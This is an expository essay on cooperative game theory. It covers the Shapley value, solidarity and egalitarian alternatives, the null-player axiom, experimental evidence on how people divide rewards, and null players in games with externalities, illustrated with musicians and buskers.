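Efficiency, linearity and symmetry still exclude most rules. In *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms*, Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026) explain that every value with these properties is the Shapley value of a rescaled game, a result they trace to Radzik and Driessen. The rescaling multiplies the worth of each coalition of s players by a constant b_s. The constant for the grand coalition must be 1, and the other n − 1 can be any numbers.

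The argument is similar to the earlier derivation of the Shapley weights. Without the null-player axiom, a coalition of s players has weight p_s in player i's payoff if i belongs to it and a separate weight q_s if not. Efficiency again requires the weights on every coalition smaller than the grand coalition to sum to zero across players, so s × p_s + (n − s) × q_s = 0. This equation fixes the ratio of q_s to p_s, and the Shapley weights satisfy it too, so any other value's weights for coalitions of size s must be a multiple b_s of the Shapley weights.

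In the example, soloists earn nothing, so the payoffs depend only on b_2. After rescaling, the duo earns 60b_2 dollars and the trio still earns $60. Musicians 1 and 2 therefore get 20 + 10b_2 dollars each, and musician 3 gets 20 − 20b_2 dollars.

| b_2 | Musicians 1 and 2, each | Musician 3 | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | −20 | |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | Shapley value |
| 1/2 | 25 | 10 | Halfway between the Shapley value and equal division |
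| 1/3 | 23.33 | 13.33 | Solidarity value |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | Equal division |
| −1 | 10 | 40 | |

The first and last rows are hard to defend as solidarity. In one, the musician who adds nothing has to pay, and in the other, that musician earns four times as much as either of the two who produce everything. Two familiar conditions exclude both rows. According to *Solidarity and fair taxation in TU games* (Casajus, 2012), a more desirable player never receives less than a less desirable one if and only if none of the constants is negative. If we also require that nobody receive a negative payoff in a game where extra players never do harm, all the constants must lie between 0 and 1.

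Béal, Rémila and Solal (2015), in *A class of solidarity allocation rules for TU-games*, describe Malawski's interpretation of constants in this range. The players arrive in random order, and a player who finds s others already present keeps a fraction b_s of their own marginal contribution, while the earlier arrivals share the rest. Under the Shapley value each player keeps their whole marginal contribution, and under equal division every player after the first keeps none of it.

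### Players who make every coalition worthless

van den Brink (2007), in *Null or Nullifying Players*, showed that changing one of Shapley's axioms leads to equal division instead. The new axiom requires a nullifying player, who reduces the worth of any coalition they join to zero, to receive 0. Equal division is the only value that satisfies this axiom, efficiency, symmetry and additivity.

The proof uses games that were no help in proving Shapley's theorem, in which one coalition T earns some amount c and every other coalition earns nothing. If T is not the grand coalition, every player outside T is nullifying, because any coalition that includes an outsider earns nothing. The outsiders therefore get 0. The grand coalition also earns nothing, so the members of T get 0 in total, and by symmetry each gets 0. If T is the grand coalition, all players are symmetric and each gets c/n. Every game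 is a sum of such games, so by additivity each player gets v(N)/n.

For the musicians, one game in the sum pays $60 only to the duo, and the other pays $60 only to the trio. Each musician gets $0 in the first game and $20 in the second.

The nullifying-player axiom gives nothing to a player whose presence reduces any coalition's earnings to zero. Few people would want to pay such a player, but the axiom also protects that player from having to pay. In the game where only the duo earns $60, musician 3 destroys the whole fee by joining. Under the Shapley value, musician 3 pays $20, and the other two receive $10 each as compensation. The nullifying-player axiom rules out this payment, so there is no money to compensate them. Additivity then extends this treatment to every game, so what smaller coalitions could have earned no longer affects the division.

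van den Brink also found a counterpart to Young's theorem. Equal division is the only efficient and symmetric value under which a player's payoff never falls when all the coalitions containing that player are worth at least as much as before. To see how this differs from Young's condition, suppose the duo earned nothing and the trio still earned $60. Every coalition containing musician 3 would be worth the same as in the original example, so musician 3 must get the same payoff, $20, in both games. The Shapley value gives musician 3 $20 when the duo needs their help and nothing when it doesn't.

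In a constant-sum game, such as a majority vote among three people, any coalition and the players outside it together earn v(N). Wang, van den Brink and colleagues (2019), in *The alpha-constant-sum games*, point out that efficiency and symmetry already imply the nullifying-player axiom in these games. If a game contains a nullifying player, v(N) and the worth of every coalition with that player are zero, so every coalition without them is worth zero too. Efficiency and symmetry then give every player zero, as the axiom requires for the nullifying player. The four axioms therefore no longer single out equal division in constant-sum games, because the Shapley value also satisfies them.

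### How the solidarity value works

Sprumont introduced the solidarity value in 1990, and Nowak and Radzik (1994), in *A Solidarity Value for n-Person Transferable Utility Games*, gave it its usual form. Their idea is that members who contribute more than the average to a coalition support their weaker partners. For a coalition S with s members, the average marginal contribution is

A(S) = (1/s) × the sum of v(S) − v(S without k) over all members k of S.

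The solidarity value uses the Shapley formula, but replaces a player's own marginal contribution to each coalition with the average marginal contribution of that coalition's members. Bora, Borkotokey and Kakoty (2026), in *A Dividend-Based Approach to the Solidarity Value*, describe this as the difference between "what they add" and "what their group adds".

In the duo, each member adds $60, so the average is $60. In the trio, musicians 1 and 2 add $60 each and musician 3 adds nothing, so the average is $40. All the other averages are zero. The weights are 1/6 for the duo and 1/3 for the trio. Musician 1 belongs to both and gets 60/6 + 40/3, or about $23.33. Musician 3 belongs only to the trio and gets 40/3, or about $13.33.

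The random arrivals give the same result more simply. Each newcomer's contribution is split equally among everyone present, including the newcomer. In a third of the orders, musician 3 arrives last, after the duo has split its $60, and the payoffs are $30, $30 and $0. In the other orders, musician 3 is already there when the second member of the duo arrives and adds $60, so everyone gets $20, and musician 3 is paid just for being present.

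The solidarity value has its own version of the null-player axiom. A player receives 0 if the members' average marginal contribution is zero in every coalition the player belongs to. With efficiency, symmetry and additivity, this condition determines the solidarity value, which can be surprisingly favorable to players who reduce the group's earnings. If the duo earns $60 and every other coalition except the trio earns nothing, musician 3 meets the condition only if the trio earns $20. A musician who costs the group $40 therefore receives nothing, and one who costs it $30 receives about $3.33.

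If the trio's fee fell, musician 3's share would reach zero at a fee of $60 under the Shapley value, $20 under the solidarity value and $0 under equal division.

Nowak and Radzik (1996), in *On Convex Combinations of Two Values*, call the Shapley value "rather severe" from a social point of view but regard the solidarity value as strongly social, and they study compromises between the two. With many players, the solidarity value can be very close to equal division. For example, if nine musicians must all play to earn a fee and a tenth adds nothing, the solidarity value gives the tenth 9% of the fee and each of the others about 10.1%.

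Nowak and Radzik also give a two-player example in which player 1 earns 1 alone, player 2 earns nothing alone, and together they earn 3. The Shapley value gives them 2 and 1, while the solidarity value gives them 1.75 and 1.25. Nowak and Radzik think player 1 might accept the smaller amount if the players have a friendship that the characteristic function doesn't reflect. They don't recommend the rule for purely economic models. This limit is sensible because player 1 gains 1 from cooperating under the Shapley value and would have no obvious reason to give a quarter of that gain to a stranger.

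### Mixing equal division with the Shapley value

A simpler compromise is to pay each player a weighted average of their equal share and their Shapley value:

α × v(N)/n + (1 − α) × the player's Shapley value.

Joosten proposed these mixtures in 1996 for weights α from 0 to 1. Each mixture sets the constant b_s to 1 − α for every coalition smaller than the grand coalition. The solidarity value is not one of them, because its constants are 1/2 for single players, 1/3 for pairs, 1/4 for trios and so on.

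When the venue's closure cut the trio's fee from $900 to $600, musician 3's Shapley value stayed at $200, so musicians 1 and 2 bore the whole loss. A mixture addresses this objection by spreading the loss across all three. With α = 1/2, musician 3 would get $250 before the closure and $200 after it, and musicians 1 and 2 would lose $125 each. *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism* (Ju, van den Brink and Funaki, 2013) uses a monotonicity condition that allows musician 3's payoff to fall, because it protects a player's payoff only when neither v(N) nor any of that player's marginal contributions falls. With efficiency, linearity and anonymity, the condition yields exactly the mixtures with weights from 0 to 1.

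Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, weaken the null-player axiom to require only that a null player receive at least 0 whenever v(N) is not negative. Combined with efficiency, linearity and symmetry, this leaves the mixtures with α of 0 or more. To limit α to at most 1, they replace symmetry with the requirement that a more desirable player never receive less than a less desirable one. In the $60 game, musician 1 receives 30 − 10α dollars and musician 3 receives 20α dollars, so any α above 1 would give musician 3 more than musician 1.

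The solidarity value fails their condition. Suppose musician 1 earns $60 alone or with musician 3, musician 3 earns nothing alone, and any group that includes musician 2 earns nothing because musician 2 spoils the performance. Musician 3 is null and the trio earns nothing, yet the solidarity value charges musician 3 about $1.67, because players share in their partners' negative contributions as well as their positive ones.

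### Solidarity as a tax

Casajus shows that every efficient, linear and symmetric value works like a tax on Shapley payoffs. The rule taxes each dividend in the hands of the players who generate it and divides the revenue equally among all n players. The tax rate can depend on how many players generate the dividend. A mixture is the special case of a flat tax at rate α. In the $60 game, a 50% tax leaves musicians 1 and 2 with $15 each and raises $30. Each of the three players then receives $10 of the revenue, so the final payoffs are $25, $25 and $10.

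It might seem fairer to let people keep what they earn alone and tax only what they earn together. Equal surplus division does this in an extreme form, paying each player their solo worth and splitting the remainder equally. Casajus and Huettner show that it too differs from the Shapley value by one axiom. Their characterization replaces the null-player axiom with the requirement that a dummifying player receive their solo worth. A player is dummifying if every coalition containing them is worth the sum of its members' solo worths.

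But exempting solo earnings can force a null player to pay even when no player lowers any group's earnings by joining it. Suppose musicians 1 and 2 can each earn $60 alone, any group containing either of them also earns $60, and musician 3 is null. The solo worths total $120, $60 more than the trio earns, so equal surplus division pays musicians 1 and 2 $40 each and charges musician 3 $20. The duo's dividend is −$60, and the rule divides that loss equally among all three musicians while leaving the two positive solo dividends untaxed.

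The same problem arises with taxes below 100%. Casajus proves that if an efficient, linear and symmetric rule never gives null players a negative payoff in games where adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth, then a zero tax on solo dividends requires a zero tax on all the others. An efficient rule that exempts solo earnings, redistributes joint earnings and protects null players in these games must therefore give up linearity or use information about the players that v does not contain.

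### Null player neutrality

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues weaken the null-player axiom in a different way. Their condition, null player neutrality, applies to any two games w and u in which player i is null and the grand coalition earns the same amount. Adding w to any third game v must give player i the same payoff as adding u. A null player may thus benefit from what the others produce, but only through the total.

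For example, suppose two safes each hold $60. One needs the keys of players 1 and 2, and the other needs only player 1's. Player 3 has no key to either, so by linearity and neutrality player 3 must receive the same amount from both. The solidarity value violates this requirement because it gives player 3 about $13.33 from the first safe and $11.67 from the second.

The values that satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and neutrality are exactly the mixtures αED + (1 − α)Sh, where ED is equal division, Sh is the Shapley value and α is any real number. The proof for three or more players starts from safes that hold $1.

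1. A player without a key gets the same amount from every safe to which they have no key, by neutrality and linearity.
2. Players 2 and 3 are symmetric when only player 1 has a key, so they get the same amount from that safe. Similar comparisons link all the other players. Every player without a key therefore gets the same amount from every safe, which we can call η.
3. If t players hold keys, the other n − t players get η each. By efficiency and symmetry, each key-holder gets [1 − (n − t)η]/t.
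4. Set α = nη. A player without a key then gets α/n, and a key-holder gets α/n + (1 − α)/t. These are the payoffs of the mixture with weight α, and linearity extends them to every game.

The proof does not depend on the size or sign of η. In a three-player game, if a null player has to pay a third of a dollar for every safe containing $1, α is −1, and if they receive two thirds, α is 2. These weights give the first and last rows of the table for the $60 game. Neutrality makes a null player's payoff depend consistently on the total, but it allows that payoff to be negative. Linearity is also essential, because additivity alone allows a pathological rule, constructed by Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues, in which a null player's payoff does not grow in proportion to the amount in the safe.

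The family was already known. Béal and colleagues note that Casajus and Huettner had derived the same mixtures, in a 2013 footnote, from the requirement that a null player receive at least 0 when v(N) = 0. Under linearity the player must then receive exactly 0, because reversing the sign of every worth reverses the sign of the payoff. Dimitrov and Sun (2025), in *Blend-in fairness and equal split*, state the requirement of exactly 0 as the weak null player property. For additive values this property is equivalent to neutrality, since subtracting one of neutrality's two games from the other leaves a game in which i is null and the grand coalition's worth is 0.

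Dimitrov and Sun then add a principle that leaves only equal division. A player's payoff in a superadditive game must not change if the other players swap names or if only that player's solo worth changes. They connect this with cultures in which people value fitting in over standing out. In the mixtures, raising a player's solo worth by $1 raises their payoff by (1 − α)/n dollars, so the principle holds only if α is 1. The principle is therefore a weak argument for equal division to anyone who thinks people who could earn more alone may deserve more.

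### Should a player who adds nothing be paid?

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object that the null-player axiom makes productive contribution the only ground for a share. They associate John Rawls with the view that the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on what those people produce. Citing Amartya Sen, they add that need, vulnerability or simply belonging to the group may justify a share. They warn that the axiom would legitimise excluding unemployed people from national income and social security.

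A defender can reply that the axiom is about measuring contribution and leaves open how to treat those who contribute little. The musicians can work out their Shapley values first and then support musician 3 from the proceeds. Casajus's tax supports this reply, because a Shapley division followed by a flat tax and equal payments produces the same payoffs as a mixture. If the musicians agree that $25, $25 and $10 is right, they receive the same amounts whether they call the $10 a share or a transfer.

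The separate arrangement is better when the claim is based on need. Because v contains no information about need, symmetry would require equal payments to two null players even if one were rich and the other seriously ill. Equal division can pay players for being members, but it can't direct money to the person who needs it most, as a separate fund can.

Membership in a group is a better reason to drop the axiom. Three friends who formed a band together may have agreed to share everything, and equal division carries out that agreement. But each payment then depends on who counts as a member. Adding a fourth musician who contributes nothing would cut each friend's payment in the $60 game from $20 to $15, but wouldn't change their Shapley values. Somebody therefore has to decide who belongs before equal division can be fair, and the rule doesn't provide a way to decide.

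The defender's reply is weakest when nobody will arrange a separate transfer, so that the division of the fee is the only chance to help musician 3. Musicians 1 and 2 can earn the full $60 without musician 3, so any positive payment to musician 3 leaves them with less than they could get by leaving. Béal and colleagues observe that solidarity sometimes needs a regulator, and cite the argument that mutual health insurance is hard to sustain without the authority of a state. Equal division faces the same difficulty, however, because it too needs the producers' consent or somebody with the power to overrule them.

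The null-player axiom is therefore optional for a rule that divides money. It suits people who want to pay for contributions and handle other claims separately. A mixture suits a group that also wants to reward membership, provided its members can agree on α. The axiom is much harder to give up for a measure of impact. Musician 3 makes no difference to any coalition, and a booking agent who saw a figure of $20 or $13.33 might wrongly conclude that hiring musician 3 raises the fee.

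## What people choose when asked to divide a reward

Economists and computer scientists have tested the axioms by describing a cooperative game to people and asking them to divide the reward. Most participants treat interchangeable players alike, but most also give something to a player who adds nothing. The evidence on additivity is mixed.

### Observers dividing other people's money

The musicians' game comes from an experiment that de Clippel and Rozen ran at Brown University and published in 2022. In it, 286 people divided money among three recipients in seven games.

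In the quiz treatment, three participants in each session answered trivia questions to fill electronic baskets with imaginary objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle frame. Only matching sets had value, so each basket was worthless alone, but two or three together could be worth money. The other participants saw what each combination of baskets was worth and divided the total among the three recipients. They earned $1 per decision whatever they chose, and the experimenters carried out one decision picked at random. In the no-quiz treatment, the recipients got the same baskets by chance. In the vignettes, participants divided the fees of three hypothetical musicians. The amounts were ten times larger, and nobody received the money.

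The rules required participants to hand out the full amount, so the experiment could not test efficiency. De Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 people who chose an unequal split in a game where all three players were interchangeable. Excluding them makes the results slightly more favourable to symmetry.

One of the seven is the earlier $60 game, in which player 3 adds nothing to what players 1 and 2 can earn together. Another is the musicians' game, where the fees are a tenth of the usual amounts in the first two treatments. The table gives the average payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in dollars, with the vignette amounts divided by ten.

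| | Game with a null player | Musicians' game |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 20, 20, 20 | 30, 30, 30 |
| Quiz | 24.30, 24.36, 11.34 | 34.02, 29.04, 26.94 |
| No quiz | 22.94, 24.06, 13.00 | 33.84, 29.96, 26.20 |
| Vignettes | 24.85, 25.61, 9.54 | 37.35, 29.59, 23.06 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30, 0 | 40, 30, 20 |

The null player received between 16% and 22% of the total on average, so the null-player axiom clearly fails. Symmetry holds on average, since in every game the differences between symmetric players' average payoffs were small enough to be due to chance. More desirable players also received more on average.

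In one of their two tests of additivity, De Clippel and Rozen compared two games that differ only in what the full trio earns, which is $40 in the first and $70 in the second. The second game is therefore the sum of the first and a game in which the trio earns $30 and any smaller group earns nothing. Under additivity, if people would split that $30 equally, each player should receive $10 more in the second game than in the first. The researchers made one comparison for each player in each treatment, and the averages were consistent with this prediction in eight of the nine.

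The other test used a game in which each coalition's worth is the average of its worths in two other games. Seven of nine comparisons were consistent with additivity, and both failures came from the vignettes. In one vignette game, 21 of the 85 participants chose the only allocation in the core. Additivity would have required them to choose the core allocation in a related game too, but that meant giving one musician everything, and only five of them did.

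A mixture of equal division and the Shapley value, with a weight of about 37% on the Shapley value, explains 98% of the variation in average choices in the quiz treatment. The weight was the same without the quiz, so people rewarded the owners of valuable baskets just as much whether or not they had earned the baskets. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that participants who didn't know how hard the quiz was may have treated its results as luck. In the vignettes, the estimated weight rose by two thirds to 61%, although De Clippel and Rozen describe the increase as about 50%.

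Individual choices varied a lot around the averages. In the quiz treatment, 35% of participants gave the null player nothing, 41% split the $60 equally, and 16% chose something between equal division and the Shapley value. In the vignettes, these shares were 27%, 26% and 41%. The average of $11.34 therefore comes mostly from combining people who would give the null player $20 with people who would give nothing.

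### Players who can earn something alone

The good fit is weaker evidence for mixtures than it seems, because no player in these seven games can earn anything alone. In three-player games with no solo earnings, efficient, linear and symmetric values differ only in the constant by which they rescale the worths of pairs, so each gives the same payoffs as some mixture. The solidarity value, for example, gives the same payoffs here as a mixture with a weight of one third on the Shapley value, which is close to the estimated 37%. These games therefore can't show whether people have the solidarity value or a mixture in mind.

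d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, gave the players solo earnings. They paid workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to divide 60 pieces of gold among three fictional people playing a video game together. After removing workers who rushed or gave nonsensical answers, they had 75 participants in an experiment with 11 games and 74 in another with 17. Participants again had to hand out the full amount.

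One of the 17 games shows why a simple mixture fails.

| Coalition | Worth |
|---|---|
| Player 1 alone | 10 |
| Player 2 alone | 10 |
| Player 3 alone | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 30 |
| 1 and 3 | 40 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 |
| All three | 60 |

The Shapley value is 30 for player 1 and 15 for each of the others. Most participants chose a division somewhere between 20 each and 30, 30 and 0. They paid players 1 and 2 the same, as the two players' solo earnings would suggest, and paid player 3 less. No weighted average of the Shapley value and equal division can produce this result, because both pay players 2 and 3 the same.

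A more general linear rule could produce it by ignoring pairs and counting only solo earnings and the total. d'Eon and Larson looked for the constants for single players and pairs that best fitted each participant's choices. Even when the three payoffs in a game could be off by a total of 10 pieces of gold, such a rule fitted only about 40% of participants, most of whom had split the gold equally in every game. The test is demanding, because a participant fails it by exceeding that margin in a single game, but the result gives little reason to think that people follow any rule of this kind.

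The first experiment also found that solo earnings matter more to people than the Shapley value implies. In one game, the players earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, and every pair earns 60. In another, they earn 15, 0 and 0 alone, and the rest of the difference between the players comes from what the pairs earn. Both games have a Shapley value of 30, 15 and 15. Fourteen participants chose payoffs close to 40, 10 and 10 in the first game, but only three did in the second. Since the solo earnings in the first game add up to exactly 60, the total being divided, those 14 may have paid each player what they could earn alone.

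### How the axioms fared online

Participants again mostly followed symmetry, paying symmetric players the same amount in 86.7% of 525 divisions. But equal division always satisfies symmetry, and at least a third of participants chose it in every game. The 70 violations therefore came from at most 350 unequal divisions, a rate of at least 20%. The violations did not consistently favour one symmetric player over the other, which suggests that they were mostly mistakes or rounding.

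People followed the null-player axiom much less often than at Brown. In the four games with a null player, they gave that player nothing in only 11% of divisions. They often gave 5, 10 or 15, and many gave an equal share of 20.

The first experiment also included a game in which every player is a dummy. The players earn 30, 20 and 10 alone, so the dummy axiom requires exactly those payoffs. At least 25 of the 75 participants still chose 20 each, which takes 10 from player 1 and gives it to player 3. This leaves player 1 worse off than they would be alone, but these participants did not find that objection persuasive, or perhaps did not think of it.

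To test additivity, d'Eon and Larson raised all three solo worths by the same amount and left every other worth unchanged. This amounts to adding a game in which the players are interchangeable and the trio has nothing to divide, so nobody's payoff should change. All three payoffs stayed the same in 258 of 444 comparisons (58.1%). Equal divisions account for 182 of those 258. Without them, only 29% of the remaining 262 comparisons satisfied the axiom.

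The online results differ from those at Brown partly because they were judged by a stricter standard. De Clippel and Rozen mainly compared averages, in which individual errors can cancel out. Apart from those who split equally, few of their participants satisfied additivity exactly either. In the test with the extra $30, only 17 people in the quiz treatment did so. But errors don't fully explain the online results, because two players' payoffs in one set of games changed by more than chance would explain. The tests at Brown also never changed solo earnings, which seem to influence people most. Additivity may therefore describe average choices well only in games without solo earnings.

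d'Eon and Larson found more support for the weaker principle that a player at least as desirable as another should not receive less. In the two experiments, 89.0% and 95.6% of divisions satisfied it, though these figures also partly reflect how many people split equally.

### Players who bargain for themselves

An observer can be generous to a null player without losing anything, but the players in Lu and Stancsics's *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (2024) had to give up some of their own earnings to be generous. Lu and Stancsics recruited 144 students in Zurich, 36 for each of four treatments. Groups of three had five minutes to agree by online chat on how to divide up to 100 points, and each person played five rounds, with new roles and partners each time. Any coalition could make an agreement and leave the others with nothing. Points were worth money, and students who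 did better in an earlier task were more likely to get a strong role.

In one treatment, two players could earn 100 points together and the third was a null player. The null player received about 20 points on average, close to the 19% and 22% that observers at Brown gave in the treatments with real recipients. The null player received nothing in only 12 of the 60 outcomes. Students behaved almost identically in the last round, when they no longer had a reason to be generous in case they became the null player later. The 60 outcomes all come from the same 36 people, so they are not independent.

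In the other three treatments, nobody could earn anything without player 1. The three players together could earn 100 points, while player 1 and either partner could earn 10, 30 or 90, depending on the treatment. These games tested the remaining axioms.

- **Efficiency** held in most outcomes, although nothing in the rules required it. The most failures came when player 1 could earn 90 with one partner, because some pairs then left the third player out and lost 10 points. In 12 of the 36 failures, the group had agreed on 33 points each and left the last point unclaimed.
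- **Symmetry** also held in most outcomes. It failed most often in the same treatment, since leaving out one of two interchangeable partners means paying them differently.
- **Linearity** received less support. The partners' average payoffs first rose and then fell as the pairs' earnings increased, and Lu and Stancsics see this as moderate evidence against the axiom.

Player 1's payoffs are only weak evidence against linearity. They averaged about 34.2, 34.9 and 40.7 points in the three games. The second game, with 30-point pairs, is a weighted average of the other two, so linearity implies an average payoff of about 35.8 in that game, 0.9 more than observed. That difference is about one standard error. Different students took part in each treatment, so differences between the groups could easily account for it.

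Lu and Stancsics also asked the students whether they agreed with the axioms. Most supported efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but the students were divided over the null-player axiom. Their answers had surprisingly little connection with the proposals they had made. Lu and Stancsics caution that some students may not have understood the axioms, which the survey explained only briefly.

A newer experiment found much less generosity to null players. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) recruited 344 students in Osaka to bargain in groups of four. In one of their games, players 2, 3 and 4 could earn 100 points together and player 1 was null. Of 172 groups, 108 formed a coalition of players 2, 3 and 4, which left player 1 with nothing, and only 20 formed a coalition of all four players.

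The bargaining rules seem to affect whether groups include the null player. In an earlier experiment with a stricter procedure, one player proposed a division and every player still in the game had to accept it. Under those rules, 18 of 40 groups included the null player, probably because proposers feared rejection. Conversation may matter too. The Zurich students sent an average of 25 messages per round, while the Osaka groups that could chat sent between two and five. In Osaka, 14 of the 84 groups that could chat included the null player, compared with 6 of the 88 that could not. These numbers are small, and the Zurich and Osaka experiments differ in many other ways, so the results don't establish that talking makes people more generous.

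Bargaining results are also hard to interpret as opinions about fairness. An Osaka student who left out the null player may have thought this unfair but wanted the points, and a Zurich student who paid the null player may have wanted a quick agreement.

### Is an equal split a considered judgment?

Equal splits are so common that the interpretation of the results depends heavily on why people choose them. Some participants may believe in equality, while others may not want to study seven numbers for a dollar or two.

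Convenience seems to be one reason participants at Brown split rewards equally. In the quiz treatment, 65% split equally in a game with a total of $30, but only 18% did so in a game with a total of $50, even though de Clippel and Rozen counted payoffs within a dollar of each other as equal. The difference in contributions can't explain this, because the Shapley value is further from equality in the $30 game. The likely reason is that 30 divides evenly by three and 50 does not. Every game in d'Eon and Larson's experiments had a total of 60, which also made an equal split easy.

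Low stakes alone don't explain equal splits. A decision in the quiz treatment had about a 1% chance of taking effect and a decision in the vignettes had none, yet people chose equal splits less often in the vignettes. The story about musicians may have made the differences between players easier to understand. Some of the Zurich groups cared enough about exact equality to give up a point for it, since 100 doesn't divide evenly by three.

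The setting can also influence which rule people choose. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants explained that video-game players usually share their loot evenly, whatever each has done. d'Eon and Larson think that a merger between companies, or a loss instead of a reward, might produce more calculated answers. Background may matter too. Students of economics-related subjects at Brown gave the Shapley value about 0.2 more weight than others did, although this result is only moderately reliable. Almost all the evidence comes from students and online workers dividing small sums in games with three or four players, so it is weak evidence of how a real band or company would share its income.

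### Fair shares and measures of contribution

None of these experiments asked participants how much each player had contributed. Someone who gives a null player $10 may know that the player added nothing but think that everyone who takes part should get something. The choices at Brown are consistent with this, since the null player received much less than an equal share on average. The results are therefore good evidence against the null-player axiom as a description of what people think is fair, but not as a condition on a measure of impact. To test the axiom as a condition of that kind, an experimenter would have to ask something like how much the group would lose without each player.

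The same distinction applies to the weight people put on solo earnings. In the game where players 1 and 2 can each earn 10 pieces of gold alone, paying player 3 least may be fair if people have a special claim to what they can earn by themselves. But concluding that player 3 contributes least would be a mistake, because the trio would lose 30 pieces without player 3 and only 20 without player 2.

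## How the construction of the game decides who is a dummy

The participants in these experiments saw the worth of every coalition, but outside a laboratory somebody has to work out those numbers. The dummy and symmetry axioms apply to v, so whoever constructs v also decides which players are dummies and which are interchangeable. There is little to decide when the players are musicians with known fees, but there is much more room for disagreement when a coalition's earnings depend on what outsiders do, or when the players are the inputs of a prediction model.

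### Players who affect coalitions they never join

Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 busk in the same square. Player 1 sings and earns $6 an hour alone. Player 2 earns nothing alone but raises player 1's takings to $12 an hour when they play together. Player 3, a drummer, earns nothing alone and adds nothing to the takings of any group. But if players 2 and 3 play together without player 1, they drown out player 1, who then earns nothing.

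| Who plays together | Hourly earnings |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Player 1 earns 6, players 2 and 3 earn 0 |
| 1 and 2 | The duo earns 12, player 3 earns 0 |
| 1 and 3 | The duo earns 6, player 2 earns 0 |
| 2 and 3 | The duo earns 0, player 1 earns 0 |
| All three | The trio earns 12 |

Economists call such an effect on outsiders an externality. An ordinary game allows only one value for player 1's solo worth, and here there are two candidates. If we choose $6, player 3 is null and the Shapley value is $9, $3 and $0. If we choose $0, the amount player 1 can be sure of whatever the others do, player 3 adds $6 to player 1, so player 3 is not null and the Shapley value is $7, $4 and $1.

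We could also take an average that gives weight t to the case where players 2 and 3 play together. Player 1's solo worth is then 6(1 − t), and the Shapley value is (9 − 2t, 3 + t, t). Player 3's hourly pay in dollars is t, which the builder of the game chose.

### Where does a player go after leaving?

The alternative is to keep both figures by using a game in partition function form, which gives each coalition a separate worth for every way the outsiders could group themselves. This form requires a new definition of a null player, because a coalition's loss when a player leaves may depend on where the player goes.

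Suppose player 3 leaves player 1 and joins player 2, which reduces player 1's earnings from $6 to $0. *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value* (de Clippel and Serrano, 2007) splits this loss into two parts. The first is player 3's "intrinsic" marginal contribution, which is zero because player 1 loses nothing while player 3 is on their own. The second is the externality caused by player 3 joining player 2, which is the whole $6. De Clippel and Serrano call a player null if all their intrinsic marginal contributions are zero, so player 3 is null.

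*Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*, a survey by Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017), gives several rival definitions of a null player. Player 3 is not null under a narrow one introduced by Bolger, which requires that a player earn nothing alone and that none of their moves between coalitions change any coalition's worth.

Other definitions assume something about where a player goes. *Steady Marginality* (2011) assumes that a player who leaves one coalition joins another existing one, because new coalitions are rare among, for example, political parties and oil companies. Macho-Stadler and colleagues describe averaging over the possible destinations, with larger coalitions more likely to attract the player.

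| Assumption about a player who leaves | Player 1's loss when player 3 leaves | Is player 3 null? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays alone | 0 | Yes |
| Joins an existing coalition | 6 | No |
| Equally likely to stay alone or join player 2 | 3 | No |
| May do either, and neither may matter | 0 or 6 | No |

All four definitions agree with the usual one when there are no externalities. A narrower definition of a null player weakens the null-player axiom, because fewer players have to receive 0.

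### Many values instead of one

Under de Clippel and Serrano's broad definition, efficiency, anonymity, additivity and the null-player axiom still single out one value, the Shapley value of the ordinary game in which outsiders always stay apart. It gives the buskers $9, $3 and $0. This value does not depend on what happens when outsiders cooperate, so de Clippel and Serrano treat it as a starting point for further payments between the players.

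Under the narrow definition, many values satisfy the same axioms, even if we strengthen additivity to linearity. Bolger presented an infinite family of them in a 1987 paper, as *A Value for Games with n Players and r Alternatives* (Bolger, 1993) notes. With three players, every choice of t gives a value that satisfies all the axioms. If t = −10, for example, player 3 would have to pay $10 an hour. These axioms determine every payoff in ordinary games, but here they don't limit player 3's pay at all.

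De Clippel and Serrano narrow the range with a monotonicity condition, under which a player's payoff cannot fall if the total effect of every move they could make rises or stays the same. Together with efficiency and anonymity, this condition limits player 1 to between $7 and $9, player 2 to between $3 and $4, and player 3 to between $0 and $1. Varying t from 0 to 1 gives these payoffs.

The oldest value for games with externalities, proposed by Roger Myerson in 1977, falls outside these limits. The survey's formula for it gives the buskers $5, $5 and $2. Myerson adapted Shapley's carrier axiom, which in ordinary games is equivalent to efficiency and the null-player axiom together. Sánchez-Pérez and Lozano-Martínez (2025) show in *Un axioma de nulidad para juegos en forma de función de partición* that the equivalence fails when there are externalities.

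In one of their examples, player 1 earns 7 alone if players 2 and 3 are together but only 5 if they are apart. Player 1 and either of the others earn 5 as a pair, all three together earn 7, and no other coalition earns anything. Player 1 is a carrier in Myerson's sense, because separating player 1 from the other two never changes what a coalition earns, provided those two stay together or apart as before. A carrier receives all of v(N), so Myerson's value gives player 1 the full 7. Yet players 2 and 3 are not null, since either of them can reduce player 1's earnings from 7 to 5 by leaving the other.

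Sánchez-Pérez and Lozano-Martínez call a player null if the other players together form a carrier. They prove that an infinite family of values, including Myerson's, satisfies linearity, symmetry, efficiency and the resulting null-player axiom. *A Null-Player Axiom for the Myerson Value in Partition Function form Games* also reports that the value is not unique, and adds that every value in the family is a combination of particular marginal contributions.

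### Should player 3 be paid for staying away?

The narrow definition needs an extra principle to single out one value. Macho-Stadler and colleagues favour one that compares two games in which player 1 alone can earn $1. In one game, player 1 earns it only if players 2 and 3 are together, and in the other only if they are apart. The principle requires players 2 and 3 to receive the same payoffs in both games. Player 1's average solo worth is t in one game and 1 − t in the other, so t must be 1/2, and the buskers receive $8, $3.50 and $0.50.

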